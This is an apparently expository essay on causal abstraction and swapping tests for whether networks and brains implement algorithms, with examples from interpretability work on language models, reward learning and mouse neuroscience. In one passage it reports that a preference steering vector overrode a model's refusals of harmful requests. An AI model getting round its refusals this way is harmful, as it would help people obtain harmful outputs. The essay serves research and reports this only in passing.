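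Taking the worst case would remove the dependence on *r*, except when *r* is exactly 0% or 100%, but Beckers and colleagues explain why this may be undesirable. Setting a room to 70°F could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. No thermostat does this, so a model of heating shouldn't fail because of it. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the user specify how likely each low-level version of an intervention is.

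Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, do the same and apply the approach to the cholesterol example. "Total cholesterol" can be a fairly good causal variable if doctors only prescribe diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, but the error is larger if they may prescribe any diet. Rischel and Weichwald still take the worst case over high-level interventions, as does *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023).

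None of these measures constrains behavior on inputs outside the chosen range. If a quarter of the inputs are of a new kind, 7 out of every 16 swaps involve at least one of them. A perfect IIA on the old inputs then guarantees only 9/16, or 56.25%, on the mixture. H1's score falls to 68.75%, which is above that minimum. If all the inputs are of the new kind, the old score guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues' classifier doesn't change this, because they test it on new inputs of the same kind as before.

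### Small errors that grow

Claims about implementation often involve several approximations in a row. A researcher may first simplify a network and then match the simplified version to an algorithm. Whether small errors in both steps guarantee a small total error depends on how one measures error.

Rischel and Weichwald give an example in which the error from two successive simplifications exceeds the sum of their separate errors. The original model has two air conditioners and a thermometer, each with a scale from 1 to 100. One simplification deletes the influence of the second air conditioner, and the next deletes the influence of the first. They compare the three models' predictions when both air conditioners are set to 100, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. The divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for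 the second, a sum of 0.61, but 1.52 between the original model and the last.

| Model | Chance of a reading above 1 |
|---|---|
| Both air conditioners matter | 39% |
| Only the first matters | 17% |
| Neither matters | about 1% |

(Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01% for the last model, but their formulas give 1.2%.) The KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability in the model being simplified. After the first step, high readings are already less likely, so making them rarer still in the second step adds less divergence than it would if measured against the original model. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the divergence at each of two steps can be arbitrarily small while the divergence between the original and final models is arbitrarily large.

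They avoid the problem by using the *Jensen–Shannon distance* instead. It depends on how well someone could guess, from a single outcome, which of two models produced it, and it never exceeds 1. With this measure, the combined error of two steps is at most the sum of their individual errors. In the example, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and their combined error is 0.37. The guarantee is limited, since ten steps with errors of 0.1 each could still add up to the maximum.

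Beckers and colleagues show that the order of abstraction and approximation also matters. If H is an exact abstraction of the system and we replace H with an approximation that is off by at most α, the total error is also at most α. If we approximate the system first and then abstract, the error can be as large as *k* times α, where *k* is the largest factor by which the mapping τ magnifies a difference between the original and approximate systems. In the hand-built network, Y is 0.01 when the answer is "no" and 0 when it is "yes". An error of 0.01 in Y alone could therefore reverse the answer, which is a difference of 1 in C, so *k* is 100.

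Errors can also appear when we swap several variables at once. For example, a network might store the two judgements in units *a* and *b*, and keep a spare copy of each. It outputs the correct answer unless *a* and *b* both differ from their spare copies, in which case it outputs the opposite. On ordinary inputs the copies always agree. If we align B1 with *a* and B2 with *b*, swapping either variable alone gives an IIA of 100%. Swapping both fails whenever both values change, which for inputs of 0s and 1s happens a quarter of the time, so the joint IIA is 75%. If the experimenter chose only swaps that change both values, the joint IIA would be 0%. The scores for single variables therefore put no lower limit on the joint score, so experimenters have to test joint swaps directly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mostly single variables, and that errors may accumulate when several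 interact.

### Where to draw the line

The definitions set no value of α or η at which a system begins to implement an algorithm. A fixed threshold for IIA would make little sense because the chance score varies with the task. It is 50% for B1 and far lower when the answer is the name of a month. Li and colleagues treat a near-perfect score as possibly adequate, a chance score as uninformative, and anything in between as a reason to investigate. This is sensible advice for research, but it leaves open which intermediate cases are implementations.

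Different measures of approximation can rank the same fits in different orders, as the reversal between H1 and the randomly failing alignment shows. We therefore have to decide which errors matter before asking how close is close enough. If all the measures ranked fits in the same order, a vague threshold would be no more of a problem than not knowing exactly how many trees make a forest.

Rischel and Weichwald suggest that the way to judge a simplified model depends on what the model is for. If we know the task, we can judge the model by the decisions it recommends rather than by how closely it resembles the original. If we don't, we need a general measure of resemblance. They also object to choosing a distance between high-level states by hand, because this requires deciding how important newly invented variables are. Their own measure avoids that decision, but it still makes a choice by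 treating every distinction between outcomes as equally worth preserving.

Any cutoff below exact agreement looks arbitrary, but if exact agreement were required, almost no trained network would implement an algorithm simple enough to be of interest. Pîslar and colleagues restrict the claim to a stated range of inputs, which keeps the standard high but makes the claim less general.

### A mistake, or a different algorithm?

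If a system disagrees with an algorithm on some inputs, we can describe it as running that algorithm with occasional errors or as running a different algorithm perfectly. The exact definition permits only the second description, since any disagreement means that the system does not implement the first algorithm. Yet we ordinarily think that a calculator with a faulty chip can make mistakes in addition, which requires the first description.

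Suppose the connection from X2 to H2 in the hand-built network breaks. H2 is then 0 on every input, and the network treats (0, 1) as a matching pair.

| First pair | H1, H2 | B1 as the network has it | "A1 equals A2" | "If A1 is 1, so is A2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With B1 aligned to H1 and H2 together, the original XNOR circuit has an IIA of 75%. A circuit whose first gate tests "if A1 is 1, so is A2" has an IIA of 100%. This second circuit has the same number of gates and the same wiring as the original, so we can't dismiss it as the original with an artificial exception added.

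The network *misrepresents* the pair (0, 1) only if its internal state means "the first pair matches". A state with a meaning is correct under some condition, and it misrepresents if it occurs when that condition does not hold. The condition cannot be "whatever is the case when the state occurs", because then the state could never be wrong. In the damaged network, H1 and H2 are both 0 exactly when the last column of the table is 1. If meaning were perfect correlation, this state would mean "if A1 is 1, so is A2", and the network would be right every time. Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem.

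Causal abstraction does not solve the problem of deciding which of two algorithms a system implements. If a state's meaning depends on which algorithm the system implements, as Geiger and colleagues hold, we can't use that meaning to choose between the two.

Beckers and colleagues prove that when an algorithm is an approximate abstraction of a system under a grouping of variables, it is an exact abstraction of some system with the same variables but different mechanisms. This holds however large the error is. An ideal network therefore exists for the wrong algorithms as well as the right one, so pointing to an ideal that the damaged network falls short of doesn't help unless we have a reason to treat that ideal as the standard.

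The reason has to come from outside the present pattern of causes and effects. It could come from the network's history, since somebody built it to test equality and it did so until a connection broke. For a trained network, it could come from the task that the training rewarded. That task is enough to call an *answer* wrong, but not to show that any internal step went wrong, because training specifies what the output should be and usually doesn't specify which intermediate steps should produce it. Similarly, a pupil who has learned a bad rule for subtraction can follow it without a slip and still get wrong answers.

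We can use new inputs to test which rule the network follows. Suppose the objects in the first pair can also be 2. The damaged network will treat (1, 2) as a match and (2, 1) as a difference, because H1 is positive only when the first number is larger. The rule "the first number is not larger than the second" predicts both results, but "the two are equal, except that (0, 1) counts as a match" wrongly predicts that (1, 2) will be treated as a difference. The order rule is therefore the better guide to what the network will do next. The engineer who built the network can agree and still call it broken, because it doesn't do what she built it to do.

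Many of the failures that researchers find in practice do not involve misrepresentation, because the network's ordinary answers are correct. Gemma answered over 98% of the questions correctly, including most of those about the middle statements, but the hypothesis about how it finds the answer failed. Li and colleagues keep only correctly answered inputs to separate failures of interpretation from failures at the task.

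For the damaged network, however, this filter would remove every input with (0, 1) as its first pair. On the remaining twelve inputs, the equality circuit and its rival both score 100%. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the inputs that the network gets wrong.

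## What swapping tests can show about a value computation

Economists often describe a choice as if the chooser had worked out how good each option is and then taken the best one. This description can predict choices well even if nothing inside the chooser represents how good an option is. Whether the chooser has such a representation is a question about which algorithm it runs, so a swapping test is a natural way to answer it.

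### A choice between two juices

Suppose an animal or a network chooses between drops of juice A and drops of juice B, and treats one drop of A as worth three of B. The simplest value-based algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- V_A = 3 × (drops of A)
- V_B = 1 × (drops of B)

It chooses A if V_A is larger than V_B, and B otherwise. V_A and V_B are *value variables*, internal quantities that represent how good an option is and determine the choice.

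Suppose the base trial offers 2 drops of A or 5 of B. The algorithm compares values of 6 for A and 5 for B, and chooses A. The source trial offers 1 drop of A or 2 of B, and the algorithm again chooses A, by 3 to 2. Copying V_A from the source into the base changes the comparison to 3 against 5, so the choice should switch to B. The algorithm chooses A in both ordinary runs, so copying the source's decision couldn't cause this switch.

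Copying V_A should have the same effect whatever the amount of B in the source. With 1 drop of A and 5 of B, the system chooses B in the source run, but V_A is still 3. A system that stored only A's lead over B would fail this test. The lead is 1 in the earlier source and −2 in this one, so copying it would reverse the choice in only one of the two cases.

A stronger test uses another juice to check whether different juices share a common scale. If juice C is worth 1.5 a drop and 2 drops of C replace A in the source, that offer is worth 3. Copying its value into V_A should reverse the choice, just as copying the value of 1 drop of A did. Four drops of C are worth 6, and copying that value should leave the choice unchanged.

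The common-scale test matters because a chooser could make all the same choices without a value variable. It could store the number of drops in each offer and look up an exchange rate for the pair of juices: 3 drops of B for one of A, 2 drops of C for one of A, and 1.5 drops of B for one of C. This table shows what each algorithm predicts when we copy the value, or the number of drops, into the base trial with 2 drops of A and 5 of B.

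| Offer in the source | Value algorithm | Quantity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A | 3 against 5: B | 1 drop at a rate of 3, against 5: B |
| 2 drops of C | 3 against 5: B | 2 drops at a rate of 3, against 5: A |
| 4 drops of C | 6 against 5: A | 4 drops at a rate of 3, against 5: A |

Copying from a trial that offers 2 drops of C can distinguish the two algorithms, while swapping between different amounts of A can't. Under the quantity rule, the copied 2 counts as 2 drops of A, because the base trial still offers A and B.

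This works only if the experimenter doesn't copy too much. If the copied state includes the identity of the juice as well as the number of drops, the quantity rule will look up the rate for C and B, compare 3 with 5, and choose B, as the value algorithm does. The supposed entailment variable in BERT passed its test this way, because it carried both words. As in that case, the experimenter can check what is recoverable from the copied state. If it holds only value, it is identical for 1 drop of A, 2 of C and 3 of B, so nobody could tell from it which juice was on offer. If the identity is recoverable, the network may not have computed a value by that point.

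Behaviour gives weaker evidence. If each juice has one value, two of the exchange rates must multiply to give the third, as they do here (2 × 1.5 = 3). A stored list of rates could also fit this pattern, but it wouldn't have to.

### Interventions in artificial networks

Researchers have looked for value-like quantities in artificial networks, but mostly with cruder interventions than a swap. They have removed a feature (ablation) or added a chosen direction to the network's activations (steering).

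Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of temporal-difference (TD) learning. In this method an agent keeps an estimate Q of the future reward from each action, and corrects it when events turn out better or worse than expected:

error = reward + γ × (best Q in the next state) − (Q of the action taken)

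new Q = old Q + α × error

Here γ is the weight on future rewards and α is the learning rate. If an agent expects 2 and receives a final reward of 5, the error is 3. With α at 0.5, its new estimate is 3.5.

Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a small text game in which each round consisted of two choices between left and right, with a reward only after the second. A TD learner predicted the model's choices better than a learner that considered only immediate rewards (negative log-likelihoods of 2729 and 2864, where lower is better). A rule that repeats past choices predicted them worse than chance. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features. One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Setting it to zero before each choice made Llama play worse and less like a TD learner. Removing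 the feature with the lowest correlation did not make Llama play less like a TD learner.

In another task, which had no rewards, Llama predicted the next step of a random walk on a network of linked points. Removing the feature that best matched the TD error reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

These ablations show that the features matter, but they show little about which algorithm uses them. Demircan and colleagues compared rival algorithms by how well they fitted choices and activations, not by what they predicted under intervention. If a feature value of zero means an error of zero, removing the feature should stop the learning and leave the old estimates unchanged, which is a definite prediction about every later choice. Worse play is compatible with many other algorithms. A swap would be more informative. An experimenter could copy an error of 3 into a run where the outcome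 matched expectations, and check whether later choices change as if Q had risen by 1.5.

More recently, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) traced similar information to a small set of neurons. These include "value neurons", which predict the value of the current state, and "dopamine neurons", which track TD errors from step to step. The paper reports causal evidence that the value neurons encode reward-related information. This claim is broader and weaker than the claim that a value determines which of two options the model picks.

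Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent was not given an explicit model of the game, but they could use linear probes to decode from its internal state, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square.

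To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

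| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Walking route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes' results for walking routes varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points, but the trained probes still did far better on average. This steering result is good evidence that the agent forms plans and follows them. It is not evidence of a value variable, because the researchers overwrote the agent's planned actions, not any estimate of how good each route was. They also describe its planning as a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. They inferred this from watching plans develop, and did not test it with an intervention for which a different search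 algorithm would predict a different result.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to the juice example. They offered the language model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which it chose to complete. From these choices they fitted a utility for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87, and at 0.83 when the training data included no tasks on the same topic.

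They then steered the model with the probe's direction, which they call the preference vector, by adding it to the activations over the text of one task and subtracting it over the text of the other. At the highest strength they report, 6% of the activations' average size, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They had trained the probe only to predict utilities, not to change choices, so parasite features are less of a concern for this result.

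Gilg and colleagues also considered whether the vector tracks what a task is about rather than how much the model favours it. The vector's scores were ordinarily higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt made the model play an evil character. The order did not reverse for a probe trained on a separate text encoder, which processes the same conversation but doesn't make the choices. This counts against the explanation that the vector tracks only what a task is about, but the evidence comes from comparing predictions, not from an intervention.

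Steering shows that increasing some quantity makes a task more likely to win. Many quantities would have this effect, including willingness to comply, and Gilg and colleagues found that the same direction could override the model's refusals of harmful requests. The effect also differed from the juice algorithm, in which a large enough V_A always wins. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one task down far enough always made it lose, but pushing it up helped only a little. Gilg and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that most ordinary tasks already score near the top of the scale.

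A common-scale swap would test the amounts as well as the direction. One would copy a poem's position along the vector into a coding task, then check whether the model now chooses the coding task over exactly those tasks it would choose the poem over. Gilg and colleagues did use swaps to locate where the choice takes place, and found that the token ending the user's turn is important in the middle layers. But the model has read both tasks by that token, so its state there may already contain a comparison.

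Probing alone can't show whether a system computes a value for each option or a comparison between them. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) makes this point about predicting which of two replies a person preferred. It reports that a linear probe picked the preferred reply in about 61% of new pairs. An earlier argument for a comparison was that a probe scoring replies one at a time had done worse than chance. But a linear probe *w* on the difference between two states computes w·(x1 − x2), which equals w·x1 − w·x2, a difference between two separate scores. Given the same features, the two kinds of probe ranked pairs almost equally well. Changing B's offer in the source, as in the juice example, would address this question for a system that makes its own choices.

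*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a genuine swap, but of text. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the model's reasoning from another that had ended in a different action, and did this 396 times, alongside 396 controls with matching reasoning. The copied text strongly influenced the model's current choice, though less so when the model already strongly preferred its eventual action. A value comparison would behave like this, since a large difference in value is harder to overturn, but so would any process that gradually commits to an action. A passage of reasoning can contain values, comparisons and conclusions, so moving it doesn't isolate any of them.

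### Relabelling the values

Even a network that passed every test with the three juices would leave something open. Let *g* be any invertible function, and define new variables W_A = g(V_A) and W_B = g(V_B). Change the last step so that it undoes *g* before comparing:

choose A if g⁻¹(W_A) > g⁻¹(W_B)

On ordinary runs this gives the same choices as before. If we copy W_A from a source *s* into a base *b*, the last step undoes *g*, recovers V_A(s), and compares it with V_B(b). The original algorithm makes the same comparison after the matching swap, so the two algorithms agree. The same argument covers swaps of W_B, joint swaps, recursive swaps, and values taken from a third juice. It is a simple case of the result that Geiger and colleagues state for every invertible translation.

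With g(v) = −v, the algorithm that picks the larger value becomes one that picks the smaller:

| Trial | V, larger wins | −V, smaller wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 drops of A, 5 of B | 6 against 5: A | −6 against −5: A |
| After copying from 1 drop of A | 3 against 5: B | −3 against −5: B |

Restricting the maps to simple ones will not rule out this rival, because the same part of the network carries both V_A and −V_A, and changing the sign is a linear operation.

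We can require that the larger number wins, which excludes −V. But the scale stays open, because doubling every value or taking its logarithm leaves the order unchanged. To fix a scale, we also have to stipulate the form of the comparison. Suppose a noisy chooser takes A 75% of the time. Two common formulas for such a chooser are:

- Difference rule: P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))
- Ratio rule: P(A) = W_A / (W_A + W_B)

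A is better by about 1.1 units under the difference rule and three times as good under the ratio rule. If W = e^V, the two rules always give the same probabilities, so we can't use a swap to find out which is right. We can also add a constant to every value under the difference rule, or multiply every value by a positive constant under the ratio rule, without changing the probabilities. Similarly, the scale of Gilg and colleagues' utilities depends on the choice model they fitted. The sign of their vector comes from the convention that a higher utility means a task the model they studied chooses more.

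Whether we use V or −V makes no difference to predicting choices, but it matters once we say what the numbers mean. Taking the greater of two goods, measured by V, and taking the lesser of two evils, measured by −V, are perhaps two descriptions of one preference. But if −V measures how good each juice is, the chooser prefers B when the amounts are equal, and systematically takes the worse offer.

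### Goals and ways of pursuing them

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about behaviour. It describes an agent by a *reward function* R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) produces it.

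For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible, because one can define a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann single out four pairs, which we can apply to the juice chooser:

| Reading | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | zero for everything | follows a fixed policy, whatever the reward |
| Wants what it does | 1 for the action it takes, 0 for the other | takes the action with the highest reward |
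| Dislikes what it does | −1 for the action it takes, 0 for the other | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Reversed preferences | the negative of its real reward | does the opposite of what its real planner would do with any given reward |

Simplicity does not single out the real pair. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and show that in any reasonable programming language the first three readings in the table are among the simplest possible. Reversed preferences are about as simple as the real ones. They also argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex, since it must specify how strong each bias is.

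They use an earlier theorem to show that whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. They regard a change of scale alone as harmless because it preserves the order of preference.

Looking inside the chooser gives evidence that its behaviour alone does not provide. If V_A passes the swapping tests, the chooser has an internal quantity by which offers can be ranked on one scale, and that quantity affects the choice. This contradicts the idea that the chooser has only a fixed policy and no goal. One could still call V_A part of the policy, but that would be a disagreement about what the word "goal" means.

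If the chooser wants whatever it does, the reward for A is 1 in both the base trial (2 drops of A and 5 of B) and the source trial (1 drop of A and 2 of B). Copying the state that carries V_A from the source into the base should then change nothing, whereas the value algorithm predicts a switch to B. The reading on which the chooser dislikes whatever it does replaces 1 with −1 and makes the same failed prediction. Both readings will fit a later stage, after the comparison, where the state records only the choice. Every chooser has such a stage, so an experimenter who tests only that stage would learn little.

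These exclusions depend on restricting the mapping. If we allow every invertible map of a layer, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies, and a network that meets its assumptions even implements the algorithm that rewards whatever the network does.

Swapping tests cannot rule out reversed preferences, whatever mapping is used, because reversing them only relabels each value v as g(v) = −v and changes the planner to match. The tests also cannot rule out some readings that replace a preference with a mistake. For example, the chooser may only want as much liquid as possible but perceive each drop of A as three. The variable that holds 6 would then be a wrong estimate of volume rather than a value, even though every number and arrow in the model would be the same.

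Observing more behaviour can help here. If lowering the variable from 6 to 3 also makes the animal reach for a smaller cup, the variable looks more like an estimate of volume. A harder case is an experiment, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Interventions might reveal whether the digits act before or after a value variable, but they couldn't establish whether a higher offer was a mistake or what the person really wanted at that moment. Armstrong and Mindermann say this requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

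### Defining a person's values by the brain's algorithm

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI proposes what those assumptions should be. Ku defines a person's utility function through the decision algorithm that the person's brain implements. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents this as a definition, not a practical method, and assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the brain and the world. Ku wrote the definition as code so that every step had to be explicit.

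An algorithm must first pass a test of implementation. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku outlines a test in which a function maps brain states to states of the decision algorithm, and two routes from a brain state to a decision must always arrive at the same result. The matching condition in causal abstraction is the same idea. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku describes the test as combining Chalmers's account of implementation with Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of explaining a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

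Many algorithms could pass, so Ku selects the one that does best on several criteria:

- It compresses the brain's causal transitions, describing them briefly.
- Its beliefs are probabilistically coherent.
- It is instrumentally rational, choosing suitable means to its ends.
- It is ambitious, explaining as much as possible.

The person's *rational* utility function is then the one this algorithm would reach if it made better decisions by its own standards, including its standards for what to value. Ku tries to exclude changes in value with other causes, such as noise, bias or mere association.

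The theorem on permissive mappings concerns networks and does not automatically carry over to brains, but its proof illustrates a danger for the implementation test, because the map it uses is a table that itself carries out the algorithm's computation. Of Ku's criteria, compression is the most likely to exclude such a map, but only if the map's length counts towards the total along with the algorithm's. A table of every possible brain state would then compress nothing. Even a strict count of length would hardly penalise −V, which adds only a minus sign.

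Ku's requirement of rationality deals with the sign in another way. It favours the reading on which people generally take the option they think better, so it rejects reversed preferences. This is a reasonable normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. But it also favours the reading on which a person wants exactly what he does, because such a person never makes a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this reading is also among the simplest. The brain's internal structure should count against this reading if the brain contains values that exist before the decision and don't depend on it. Ku's proposal therefore needs a strict implementation test, which brings back the question of which maps to allow.

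The open scale came up in a discussion of the outline. Ku had used *ordinal* utilities, which only rank outcomes, and a commenter asked how to choose between the middle outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. With utilities of 0, 4 and 10, the gamble averages 5, which is higher than the middle outcome's 4. Taking square roots preserves the ranking but gives 0, 2 and about 3.2, so the gamble averages about 1.6, which is lower than the middle outcome's 2. Ku agreed that the utilities would have to rank gambles as well as outcomes. Ranking gambles fixes the scale, apart from the choice of zero and unit, if we also stipulate that a rational agent chooses the option with the highest average utility.

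Another commenter objected that a brain's values depend on what it is connected to. A simple thermostat closes a switch when a metal spring bends, but we can't say what temperature it is trying to bring about until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that more complex ones come to refer to external things by reasoning about the causes of those states. This is about how thoughts get their meaning, and it leaves the thermostat's goal undetermined. Adding the heater or air conditioner to the causal model would determine the goal, because interventions on the switch would then warm or cool the room. The same extension doesn't help distinguish V from −V, since we already know which juice the chooser gets.

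## Whether the test can be run on a brain

Copying V_A from one run into another takes a few lines of code in an artificial network, but every part of that operation raises a problem in a monkey or a mouse. Better equipment may solve some of these problems, while others affect what a successful swap would mean.

### What a swap needs

| A swap needs | In an artificial network | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
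| A causal model of the system | The program supplies it | Researchers have to infer it from partial data |
| A record of the relevant state | Every activation, exactly | A sample of cells, often through an indirect signal |
| A way to write that state | Overwrite the numbers | Add or suppress activity with current or light |
| The same base run again | Restart with the same input | No two trials start from the same state |
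| A system that stays the same | Freeze the weights | Learning continues throughout |

Even a perfect wiring diagram of a brain would leave out the rule by which each cell turns its inputs into an output. Researchers are still working out which regions of the human brain affect which others. *A data resource from concurrent intracranial stimulation and functional MRI* presents data from 26 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Researchers passed current through some of the electrodes while a scanner measured the effects across the brain. Theorists of causal abstraction cite work by Julien Dubois and colleagues as an application to human brains. In 2020, Dubois and colleagues proposed combining this kind of stimulation with algorithms that infer a causal graph of brain regions from scans. This would help build a low-level model, but it would not test whether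 any algorithm is an abstraction of that model. A whole region is also a very coarse variable to search for something like V_A.

Setting a neural state is harder than recording one. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but stimulation with current or light mostly leaves those causes in place and adds activity. Suppose the cells that carry V_A fire 6 times a second in the base trial and 3 times a second in the source. The experimenter has to remove 3 spikes a second from exactly these cells while the animal is still looking at the larger offer. A second hard intervention on the same variable also replaces the first, whereas two pulses that each add 3 spikes a second may together add 6. To set a firing rate by adding activity, the experimenter would have to measure the cells during the trial and supply only the difference between their current rate and the target.

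A brain, like Putnam's rock, surely never returns to the same total state, so an experimenter can't run the same base trial with and without the swap. The experimenter has to compare averages over many similar trials instead, using the probabilistic version of the matching condition. These averages can hide a mismatch. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a swap reverses the choice at random half the time. A brain would match it on average even if the animal was thirsty on half the trials and the swap always worked on those and never on the others. Noise also limits the score. If a monkey takes the less valuable offer on 10% of ordinary trials, a deterministic algorithm can hardly reach an IIA much above 90%, however good the alignment is.

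Brain cells also affect themselves through loops, which the causal models in this theory usually exclude. The standard solution is to treat a cell's activity at each moment as a separate variable, so that loops become chains through time. The experimenter must then decide which moments belong to V_A. If the experimenter writes a value of 3 into the cells for a tenth of a second and stops, the offer on the screen may quickly drive them back to 6. A failed swap could therefore mean that the cells do not carry V_A, or only that the brain restored the old value. Holding the cells at 3 for the whole decision avoids this problem, but it is a stronger intervention because it fixes the variables for every moment of the decision.

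Finally, the animal may learn from the test. If a swap makes a monkey choose B, it drinks B, and the result may change its later choices. Experimenters can mix altered and ordinary trials at random, which spreads slow changes evenly over both kinds, but they can't freeze the animal's synapses the way they can freeze a network's weights.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked what neuroscientists would learn if all these problems were solved and they could record and alter a system completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari games console, and had it start up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the cycle in which it reads, decodes and carries out each instruction,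 so Jonas and Kording could check what the usual methods of neuroscience revealed against what was already known.

They first removed the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases the removal had no effect, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that the games use differently, but a similar result in a brain might lead researchers to describe an area as specialized for Donkey Kong.

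Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of those that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few dimensions, some of which followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but nobody could reconstruct the chip's instruction cycle from them.

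Jonas and Kording's study sometimes makes people despair about neuroscience, but it is less relevant to swapping tests, because none of the methods they tried starts with a candidate algorithm. They say that testing the right structure would be fairly easy if one had a way to hypothesise it. Someone who suspected that the chip adds two stored numbers could replace one of them with its value from another run and check whether the sum changes accordingly. Complete access to the chip makes this test possible, but the experimenter still has to think of addition and find where the chip stores the numbers. A search such as DAS can help find the location once someone has proposed an algorithm.

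### From recording a state to writing one

Experiments on brains differ in how much they constrain the algorithm:

| Experiment | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity that follows a variable | The cells carry information about the variable | Whether anything uses it |
| Silence or damage the cells | The behaviour depends on them | What they compute |
| Stimulate the cells | More activity changes the behaviour in some direction | Which variable changed, and by how much |
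| Write in a specific state | That state has the effect an algorithm predicts | Rival algorithms that predict the same effect |

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, came close to the last row. They studied cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, that earlier experiments had linked to aggression in male mice. Recordings had suggested that these cells form a *line attractor*, a network whose joint activity can rest at any point along a line and drifts back to the line if pushed off. The position along the line could store a quantity, here how strongly a mouse is roused to fight.

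Recordings alone could not establish that the cells themselves hold the activity in place. A steadily rising signal from elsewhere in the brain might produce the same pattern. The researchers needed to push the activity and see where it went, but their microscope required the mouse's head to be fixed, and a mouse with a fixed head can't fight. They took advantage of the fact that many of the same cells respond when a mouse watches other mice fight. The experiment then went as follows:

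1. Record the cells while the mouse watches a fight, and fit a model of their joint activity. The model had one slow dimension, which corresponds to the line, and one fast dimension at right angles to it.
2. Take the fighting mice away.
3. Pick five cells that contribute strongly to the slow dimension and respond reliably to light, and switch them on with light for 2 seconds. Wait 20 seconds and repeat.

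In eight mice, each early pulse moved the activity further along the line, and the effect levelled off after the third. Between pulses the activity decayed slowly but did not return to its starting point. Slow-dimension cells that the light had not targeted showed the same build-up, so the five targeted cells were evidently acting through a network. When the researchers stimulated five fast-dimension cells instead, the activity left the line and soon returned to roughly the point it had left, even when earlier pulses had already moved it along the line. Stimulating randomly chosen cells that belonged to neither dimension did not move the activity in either direction.

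These results are strong evidence that this part of the hypothalamus can accumulate and hold its inputs, as the fitted model predicted. However, the experiment differs from a swap, which records a state on one occasion and writes it in on another. Vinograd and colleagues gave five cells a pulse and let the rest of the network respond, so they predicted the direction and duration of the change but specified no end state in advance. The effects of the pulses also accumulated, whereas repeating the same overwrite would change nothing further.

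The experimenters measured further neural activity as the output. The mice's behaviour did not visibly change, so the experiment did not test whether the position on the line controls aggression. To test this, one could record the position after a mouse has watched a long fight, recreate that position in the same mouse when it has only just met an intruder, and check whether the mouse attacks as readily as it would after the long fight. Some effect on behaviour seems achievable, since earlier work found that reactivating cells of this kind could provoke attacks.

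### Cells that follow the value of a juice

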